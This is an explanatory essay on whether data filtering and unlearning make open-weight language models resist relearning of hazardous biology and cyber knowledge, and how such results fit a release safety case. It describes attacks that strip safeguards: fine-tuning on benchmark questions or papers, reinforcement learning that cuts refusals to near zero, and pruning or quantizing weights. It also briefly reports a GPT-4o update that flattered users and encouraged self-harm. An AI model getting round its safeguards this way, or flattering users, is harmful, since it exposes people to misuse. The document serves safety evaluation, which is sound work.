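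### Rosati and colleagues' objection

Even the amount of computing an attacker needs may be lower than the *Deep Ignorance* test suggests. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Domenic Rosati and colleagues call the measured resistance an artefact of parameterization, which affects how fast a model learns but not what it answers. They changed the parameterization of two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, without extra data or training, and then fine-tuned them on WMDP biology questions.

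They trained on 1,173 of the questions and held out 100. Each run lasted 293 updates, and they repeated each run three times with the training questions in a different order. The table gives average accuracy at the end of training.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, altered to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
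| Filtered, altered to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, the altered filtered model slightly outscored the unfiltered one. This result is the main evidence for the claim that filtering may add little or no resistance. But the attacker already has the answers to the training questions, so accuracy on the held-out questions measures uplift more directly.

On those questions, the altered filtered model scored six points below the unfiltered one. The gap was 14.7 points before the alteration, so the alteration closed about three-fifths of it. The experiment is too small to show whether the remaining six points are a surviving advantage of filtering or chance. With 100 questions, the sampling error on a score in this range is about five points, and repeating the runs doesn't reduce it much because all three used the same questions.

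Shortcuts in the test make the lower scores hard to interpret. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of biology questions, about as well as the unaltered filtered model did on the held-out ones, so that model may have learned very little biology. O'Brien and colleagues used cleaner subsets to avoid this problem, whereas Rosati and colleagues used all 1,273 questions. The altered filtered model's 54.0% is harder to explain by answer length alone.

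The two attacks also differ in training data and length. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers for about 10,000 steps, while Rosati and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own questions for 293 steps. It is unclear whether the altered model would keep its advantage over a long attack or would also learn faster from papers. The mathematical argument covers plain gradient descent, and Rosati and colleagues say that other training algorithms need their own analysis.

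The result for the altered unfiltered model is harder to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*. This model had learned the material in pretraining, yet it typically took 225 updates to reach 60% on the training questions, compared with 150 for the ordinary filtered model. Slow relearning therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues also prove the converse, that a model can be ignorant and still learn quickly. In their simplest example, the input $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the correct answer is $X$ itself, and the model predicts $aX$. With $a = 0$ the model always answers zero and reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its training error is

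$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

which has a slope of $-1$ at $a = 0$. One update with a step size of 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, and the model is then right every time. The model had no information about the answer, but it was already set up to learn it.

Something similar may happen in real models. Rosati and colleagues trained a small language model to sort news articles by topic. A pretrained version that had not been trained on the task learned the target topics in about 75 updates, while a version with random weights had not learned them after 1,000. If general knowledge speeds up learning this much, a highly capable filtered model might learn hazardous biology faster than the weak *Deep Ignorance* models did. Rosati and colleagues claim that the absence of knowledge can't guarantee slow recovery on its own, but they don't conclude that filtering is useless.

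The dispute matters because an attacker can choose the cheapest method that works:

$$c_1 = \min_{a\,\in\,\text{possible attacks}} c(a) \;\le\; \min_{a\,\in\,\text{tested attacks}} c(a)$$

A relearning experiment can therefore show that an attack needs no more than a certain amount of resources, but it can't show that every attack needs at least that much. O'Brien and colleagues accept that other attacks would probably work better than theirs. Outside testing has already weakened the claims made for many post-training defences. According to *Open Technical Problems*, their developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best defence that outsiders have tested withstood only several hundred steps. Estimates of the resources an attacker needs are also hard to compare, because studies of tamper resistance use different attacks, assumptions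 about the attacker and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this with a toolkit for running a common set of attacks on different models and defences.

### Counting the tokens an attacker needs

One way to measure an attacker's effort is to count how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER* for models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They left the most medical fifth of the text out of pretraining. To suppress what the model might still learn about medicine, they ran one step of gradient ascent on some of the excluded documents after every 50 ordinary training steps.

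They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on public papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as a model pretrained on all the data. For each model they used the settings that reached this level with the fewest tokens, so that no defence looked stronger because the attack was badly tuned. This test comes closest to the situation of the attacker with scattered public papers.

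The table gives the results for the largest models. Its last column converts tokens into papers, assuming each paper is about 6,200 tokens long, the average length of a document in the WMDP biology set.

| Protection | PubMed tokens needed | Equivalent in papers |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.10 million | 16 |
| The same filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 24 |
| Filtering out individual tokens | 0.23 million | 37 |
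| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during pretraining | 2.09 million | 340 |

With suppression during pretraining, the attack took about 20 times the resources it took with document filtering alone. The factor was only three in the smallest model, so the benefit grew with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) introduced the filtering of individual tokens and found that it could reduce medical ability as much as document filtering, with less damage to general biology ability. Token filtering also made the relearning attack harder, but by far less than suppression did.

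All of these requirements are tiny in absolute terms. A student could download 340 public papers in a day. Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and that every method they tested eventually failed.

These numbers seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which the filtered models still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens. That is about 3,000 times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed to catch up. The models and filters differ, but much of the discrepancy probably comes from different measures of recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which may take only a few examples. WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts, and a few papers will contain very few of them.

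Glarou and Jaggi's results on medical questions suggest that this distinction matters. They continued the attack on their two largest models well after each had caught up on PubMed text. The suppressed models still did worse on the questions than the models with document filtering alone, so some protection remained, but their advantage over token filtering had disappeared. The number of tokens an attack needs therefore means little unless we also know what the attacker can do with the model afterwards.

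### Fixing the attacker's budget

The alternative is to fix the amount of fine-tuning and measure how well the model performs at the end. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* to test a defence meant to make the model itself slow to learn. They first fine-tuned a disposable copy on sample hazardous text and recorded which internal units became more active. They then retrained the original so that those units operate where their response to such text is almost flat. Gradient descent changes a weight according to how strongly that weight affects the output, so an attacker's training should have little effect through these units.

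In the WMDP experiments, the defender and the attacker used different source documents, and the attack on Zephyr-7B lasted 150 updates. After 125 updates, the model with gradient sealing scored 34.1% on biology, and the undefended model scored 65.4%. RMU did almost as well as gradient sealing, at 34.8%, and was slightly better on the paper's other two biology measures. On cybersecurity, gradient sealing scored 30.2% and the best rival method scored 31.1%. Differences of less than one point are too small to rank the methods.

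RMU's good result suggests that Li, Wang and colleagues' attack was weak. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on some of the WMDP biology facts, its accuracy on the others rose from 26.7% to 49.8%. Li, Wang and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate in the main *Deep Ignorance* attack and about 1.5% as many updates. If a model still scores badly after a little fine-tuning, an attacker would need more to restore the knowledge, but that could mean slightly more or a thousand times more.

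They also tested whether the defence could stop a model from learning facts about invented authors that it had never seen. On the largest Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, the defence gave almost no protection when the defender's and attacker's data differed. After five passes, the model scored 92.9% with the defence and 90.9% without it on a measure of how much of the answers it could reproduce. When both sides used exactly the same data, the defence cut the score to 45.1%. A developer can't know in advance which papers an attacker will collect, so the result with different data better indicates how much the defence would hinder a real attacker.

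## What relearning tests can support in a safety case for open-weight release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, someone has to decide whether results from relearning tests are good enough to rely on. A safety case gives the reasons for that decision. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, require it to explain why the evidence is good enough to conclude that the risk is acceptable for the particular way people will use the system. Safety cases are much older than language models, and Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

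Reviewers of a safety case assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. A developer who wants to publish the weights therefore has to show that relearning gives attackers little uplift, and a lack of evidence either way counts against the release. In a research debate, a critic can point out that a successful relearning attack doesn't demonstrate uplift, but that isn't enough for a safety case.

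### How an inability argument works

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could use. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A control argument is that the developer's restrictions prevent one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause harm but reliably won't, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

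An inability argument is the natural choice for an open-weight release, because it's the only one of these arguments that assumes the developer has no control over the model. Control arguments require secure weights, and a user can fine-tune away the good behaviour that a trustworthiness argument relies on. Clymer and colleagues list unlearning among their examples of control arguments. That seems right for methods that only suppress knowledge, so a developer can't base an inability argument on unlearning without showing that the knowledge is gone from the model.

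To build an inability argument, the developer first has a red team, people who play the attacker, work out how someone could cause harm with an unrestricted model. The red team then designs harmless proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could help with those plans. The developer shows that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, and argues that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it. The developer must also argue that later modifications won't change the result and that the red team was about as resourceful as real attackers.

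*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through these steps for cyber attacks. It begins with a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In its example, a technical person with no security expertise wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can test this directly, so the evaluators use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The developer has to show that the model can't raise the non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled category of attacker.

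Any such substitution assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks closely enough, and Goemans and colleagues state this as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. They also attach "defeaters", which are specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. One is that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks the model does badly on. A successful relearning attack is also a defeater, and it matters which claim it defeats.

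Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to set the pass mark by measuring how well the same people do with only an internet search. For an attack that uses the full hazardous data, the equivalent would be to measure how well people do with those documents alone. Most relearning experiments have no such human baseline.

### An example for an open-weight release

Suppose a developer has filtered hazardous biology out of a model's training data and wants to publish the weights. The safety case below is invented and much shorter than a real one would be. Its objective is that the release should not noticeably raise the chance of a biological attack. It covers attackers without specialist training who can spend up to 50,000 dollars and collect public papers, and it applies for two years after release. The developer makes four claims:

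- Absence: the released model lacks the hazardous knowledge.
- Resistance: it still lacks that knowledge after any modification open to these attackers.
- Coverage: a model that fails the proxy test can't give the help that a real attack requires.
- Baseline: any help the model can still give adds little to the search engines, papers and other models that these attackers already have.

A low WMDP score and a record of the filtering would support the absence claim, and relearning attacks would test the resistance claim. For coverage, the developer would need experts to compare the proxy questions with the obstacles an attacker faces. The baseline claim needs a comparison with other tools, preferably with people attempting a realistic task.

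The claims are more fragile together than they look separately. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false, but suggest that later safety cases could assign probabilities. If the developer is 90% confident in each of the four claims, the probability that all of them are true could be as low as 60%:

$$P(\text{all four true}) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{4}(1-p_i) = 1 - 4(0.1) = 0.6$$

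If the claims are independent, the probability is about 66%. The release could still be safe if one of them were false. For example, an attacker might recover the knowledge but get little use from it, in which case the baseline claim would be enough. But the developer would then need much better evidence for the baseline claim than if the model really lacked the knowledge.

Buhl and colleagues give an example of an objective in which the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million a year. No relearning experiment can support a figure like that. Goemans and colleagues prefer a qualitative limit because they don't think anyone can yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably.

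### What each relearning result does to the claims

| Result | Effect on the safety case | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Benign data restores the knowledge | Defeats absence for every attacker who can fine-tune | Whether the knowledge adds much to public sources |
| Partial hazardous data restores held-out facts | Defeats any claim that the developer removed the knowledge | Whether attackers within the scope have such data |
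| Full hazardous data restores the knowledge | Defeats only the claim that nobody can teach it to the model | Whether the trained model adds much to the documents |
| Full hazardous data fails to restore it | Strongly supports resistance to the attacks tried | Other attacks, and documents supplied in the prompt |

A developer can sometimes make a safety case hold by narrowing its scope, for instance by excluding attackers who have specialist data. This doesn't work if benign data, such as encyclopedia text, restores the knowledge, because anyone can get that data. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, training on WikiText undid circuit breaking, so a developer who relied on that method could no longer claim that the knowledge was absent or that the model resisted relearning. The baseline claim would have to cover everything the original model knew.

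If training on some of the hazardous data restores held-out facts that a control model can't produce, the developer can no longer claim that unlearning removed those facts. The claim that the model resists relearning attacks fails only for attackers who have enough related facts to carry one out. The developer could limit the safety case to attackers who have no related facts, but this would be hard to defend in biology, where many of the related papers are public.

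A model that recovers hazardous knowledge after training on the full hazardous data may have had none of it beforehand, if a control model that never had the knowledge learns it just as fast. The recovery still contradicts the resistance claim as worded in the example, because the modified model now has the knowledge. The developer could instead make the narrower claim that no modification gives attackers more help than they could get from their own documents.

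This narrower claim restates the critics' argument, and in a safety case the developer has to support it. A recovered test score is not evidence for or against it. The four-way trial proposed earlier would provide the right evidence. Until someone runs that trial, the developer can rely only on the argument's plausibility, and the argument is least plausible for novices who download a model that someone else has fine-tuned.

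The best result for a developer is for an attack with full hazardous data to fail, because most real attackers would have worse data. Even then, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gives good reason to doubt that resistance to one attack setup carries over to another. Clymer and colleagues list more ordinary reasons why fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability, such as a failure of the training process or too little variety in the data. A developer can check for these by running the same attack on a model known to store the knowledge. If the attack fails there too, it was probably too weak to show anything.

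Goemans and colleagues suggest a stopping rule for these tests. Evaluators should keep revising their prompts, fine-tuning and tools until they see no more failures with accidental causes and further effort brings diminishing returns. The rule is demanding when evaluators have to account for stronger attackers. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case allows for additional training that uses over 10% of the computing power spent on pretraining. The *Deep Ignorance* models were pretrained on 550 billion tokens, and the main attack used 305 million, or about 0.06% of that number. An attack at the 10% level would need 55 billion tokens, about 180 times as many as the main attack used.

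At the rental price assumed earlier, this larger attack would cost about $18,000, well within the example's $50,000 budget. But 55 billion tokens equals more than 360 passes over the WMDP biology forget set, so the attacker would run out of relevant text long before money. Developers who test resistance therefore need to vary the data at least as much as the length of training.

A model that withstands relearning may still be able to use documents the attacker supplies, as the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could, so the resistance claim would have to cover prompts and search tools as well as changes to the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers on the web in their own field. It says the same may be true of language models, but reports no known direct test on large models. If so,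 a model that lacks knowledge of a subject would be a less useful research assistant even with full access to the internet, which would be a point in favour of filtering.

None of these results supports the coverage claim. A model could score at chance on WMDP before and after every attack and still help someone work out why their cell cultures keep dying, because the benchmark doesn't test this kind of troubleshooting.

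### Why publication makes the attacker harder to limit

The developer in the example chose the attackers and the time limit. If the model is closed, the developer can partly enforce both by checking who uses it and ending access when the safety case expires. Goemans and colleagues' template includes monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that the emergency plan can't work for an openly released model, so such a model needs a more future-proof analysis of the risks.

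According to *Open Technical Problems*, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. In other industries, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains, a developer maintains the safety case until the system is decommissioned. Nobody can decommission a model that is on thousands of private computers, and revising its safety case does not change those copies.

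The attackers also change. If the cost of a successful attack halves every $h$ years, then after $t$ years it is

$$c_1(t) = c_1(0)\,2^{-t/h}$$

In an invented example with $h = 1$, an attack that costs 20,000 dollars at release costs 5,000 after two years and 1,250 after four. A safeguard that kept out everyone with less than 5,000 dollars would stop doing so after two years, just as the two-year safety case expired. The cost could also fall to almost nothing in a day if someone published a good dataset or a fine-tuned model.

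Clymer and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with later modifications to a model. A developer can monitor the model's capabilities after release, but this requires secure weights. Alternatively, the developer can forecast how much the model might improve and show that it would still be far from dangerous. Only the forecast is available for an open-weight model, so the margin has to be large enough to cover errors in the forecast.

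Goemans and colleagues note that some attackers, especially states, may have better data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities. A model might learn from these examples of successful work how to find vulnerabilities that the state doesn't know about. Critics of relearning tests would reply that the state already knows the vulnerabilities in its collection. That is a fair reply for the facts themselves, but for skills the model could learn from them, the attacker's better data is a greater problem for the developer than the critics' argument suggests.

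The baseline claim can also become easier to defend over time, even as the resistance claim gets weaker. If better models become freely available, an old one adds less to what attackers already have. This only helps a developer whose model isn't itself among the best available.

A staged release could provide some evidence before the decision becomes final. The developer could first offer the model through a service that lets customers fine-tune it, and see what they manage to do. *Open Technical Problems* notes that a developer doing this would usually want to leave the fine-tuning data unrestricted, so as to observe realistic misuse. However, a careful attacker who expects the weights to be released in a few months can wait for them instead of using the service.

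### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to estimate what attackers could do with gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. They simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch. By contrast, the main *Deep Ignorance* attack would cost perhaps 100 dollars.

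They mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks instead of training it to predict documents. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero, and then trained it separately for each subject.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Public and internal question sets, and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find | 264 capture-the-flag challenges |
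| Tools | Web browser | Web browser and a terminal with security software |
| Comparison models | OpenAI o3, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | OpenAI o3 |
| Result against o3 | One point ahead on one in-house test, behind on the others | No better on any test |

The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally more capable in biology than the other open-weight models, although several differences were small or within the margin of error. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

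Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and adding the browser. For example, on long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks where the model had to chain several steps together, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues also estimated what an attacker could gain by trying again and again. They used the formula

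$$P(\text{success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success in one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for a model's tendency to fail in the same way each time. With $\alpha$ below 1, a retry is worth less than an independent attempt. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. In their view, well-resourced attackers could afford this when searching open-source code in private, but it would probably deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

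Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Of the four claims, the case mostly concerns the baseline, since it compares the model with tools that already existed and doesn't depend on the model being ignorant of biology.

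OpenAI would have had difficulty arguing that gpt-oss lacked hazardous biology knowledge. It had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect. The comparison is much less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance* because it involves two different models, and it doesn't show what filtering out the most hazardous documents achieved.

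The study by Wallace and colleagues gives strong evidence of resistance to attackers with money and skill, but weaker evidence for attackers who also have hazardous data. Its simulated attacker never fine-tuned the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and Wallace and colleagues say that putting them back might have produced further gains. An attacker with over a million dollars could probably pay people to collect similar documents. The study also didn't test whether such an attacker would gain much from the model.

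The study had better coverage than experiments that rely only on WMDP. One new test had three troubleshooting questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, which experts had written down from their own work and which were not available online. A model can't answer these questions by remembering a published source. But nobody in the study used gpt-oss to carry out a task, so any conclusion about uplift has to be drawn from the model's own scores.

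The baseline may be too low in one respect and too high in another. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But they also used a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology requests, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public version. If jailbreaks worked less well than that, gpt-oss added more than the comparison suggests. OpenAI could also withdraw o3 or strengthen its safeguards, whereas gpt-oss would remain available.

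Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If each of five releases scores four points higher than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but together the releases add 20 points. An open-weight safety case therefore needs an absolute limit as well as a baseline. OpenAI used its "High" level as the limit and judged that gpt-oss was below it.

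### The filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by November 4. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. No outside group verified the scores.

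Even if the scores are accurate, they rule out a claim that the capability is absent, because the filtered model kept about 90% of the other version's score and still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was more modest: "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a baseline claim that depends on which models count as the frontier. If the frontier includes closed models whose safeguards stop attackers from using them fully, an open-weight model could stay behind it and still be the best tool an attacker can get.

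Relearning is also less important here than it would be for a model that had lost the capability. Even if no amount of fine-tuning could undo the filtering, it would reduce the model's success rate on this test by only 9.5 points. An attacker could use the remaining capability without fine-tuning. They might also make up for the lost points by trying again. If the model's failures were independent between attempts, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 81.0% to 96.4%, although the model would probably fail many of the same tasks twice.

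Researchers could test how durable the filtering is by fine-tuning the filtered and unfiltered versions on the same cyber material and comparing how fast they improve. Moonshot is in the best position to do this because it has the unfiltered version and the internal test. An outside group with only the published weights could measure how much the filtered model improves, but it would lack the unfiltered version as a control. The model's size would also limit who could run the experiment. Moonshot places it in the three-trillion-parameter class, hundreds of times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models. The hardware needed would also keep many attackers from fine-tuning the model themselves, but they could use a fine-tuned copy once someone else published one.

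Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to become less useful as models improved, because models would eventually have the dangerous capabilities. They thought developers would then have to argue that safeguards prevent misuse. The developer of a closed model can make that argument by pointing to monitoring and access controls. Moonshot can't do the same for published weights, so if a future version is clearly dangerous even after filtering, its remaining options are to find a more effective way to remove the capability or to keep the weights private.

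### The standards still missing

Reviewers would have no agreed standard for judging a safety case for either of these models. In *Open Technical Problems*, an October 2025 survey, Stephen Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released that year, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned curating training data for safety. Only OpenAI had reported testing its model against deliberate tampering, and none of the reports mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may have used methods they didn't report.

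Developers have no agreed set of attacks to test. Most tests use fine-tuning, but an attacker can also delete some of a model's weights, store the weights at lower precision or merge them with another model's. Each of these methods has weakened safeguards in some cases. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied these methods as deliberate attacks on models trained to resist tampering. Even for ordinary fine-tuning, nobody knows which settings a developer needs to test, and testing all of them would cost too much.

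Researchers also report resistance to relearning in different units, including steps, tokens, computing power and effort. Even results in the same unit can mislead. Suppose one developer's safeguard withstood 10,000 steps and another's withstood 1,000. If each step used one passage of text in the first test and 16 of the same length in the second, the safeguard that seemed weaker withstood more training data, 16,000 passages instead of 10,000. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, developers may have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

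The most useful standard for resolving the dispute over uplift would require developers to describe the attacker's training data. A developer who reports a relearning test should say whether the attacker's text contained the tested answers, related facts or no hazardous content, and how a control model performed after the same training. Without this information, a reviewer can't tell whether the result is evidence about whether the knowledge was absent, how well the model resists relearning it, or only how well the model learns. The developer should also report how the model performs when given the same text in its prompt.

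Reviewers may also have to take the developer's word that the data was filtered. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could one day let a developer prove that a training run excluded certain data without revealing the rest. These methods currently need far too much computing power for models with billions of parameters. Even if they became practical, they would prove only that the data was excluded, and a model might still have worked out some of the missing knowledge from what remained.

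Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators read every safety case alongside a "risk case", in which independent experts argue that the system is dangerous. For relearning, these experts could choose their own data and attack settings, which would reduce the developer's freedom to pick a favourable test. They would need enough time and computing power to make a serious attempt. They would also need the weights before release, because the developer could not withdraw the model if they found a successful attack afterwards.
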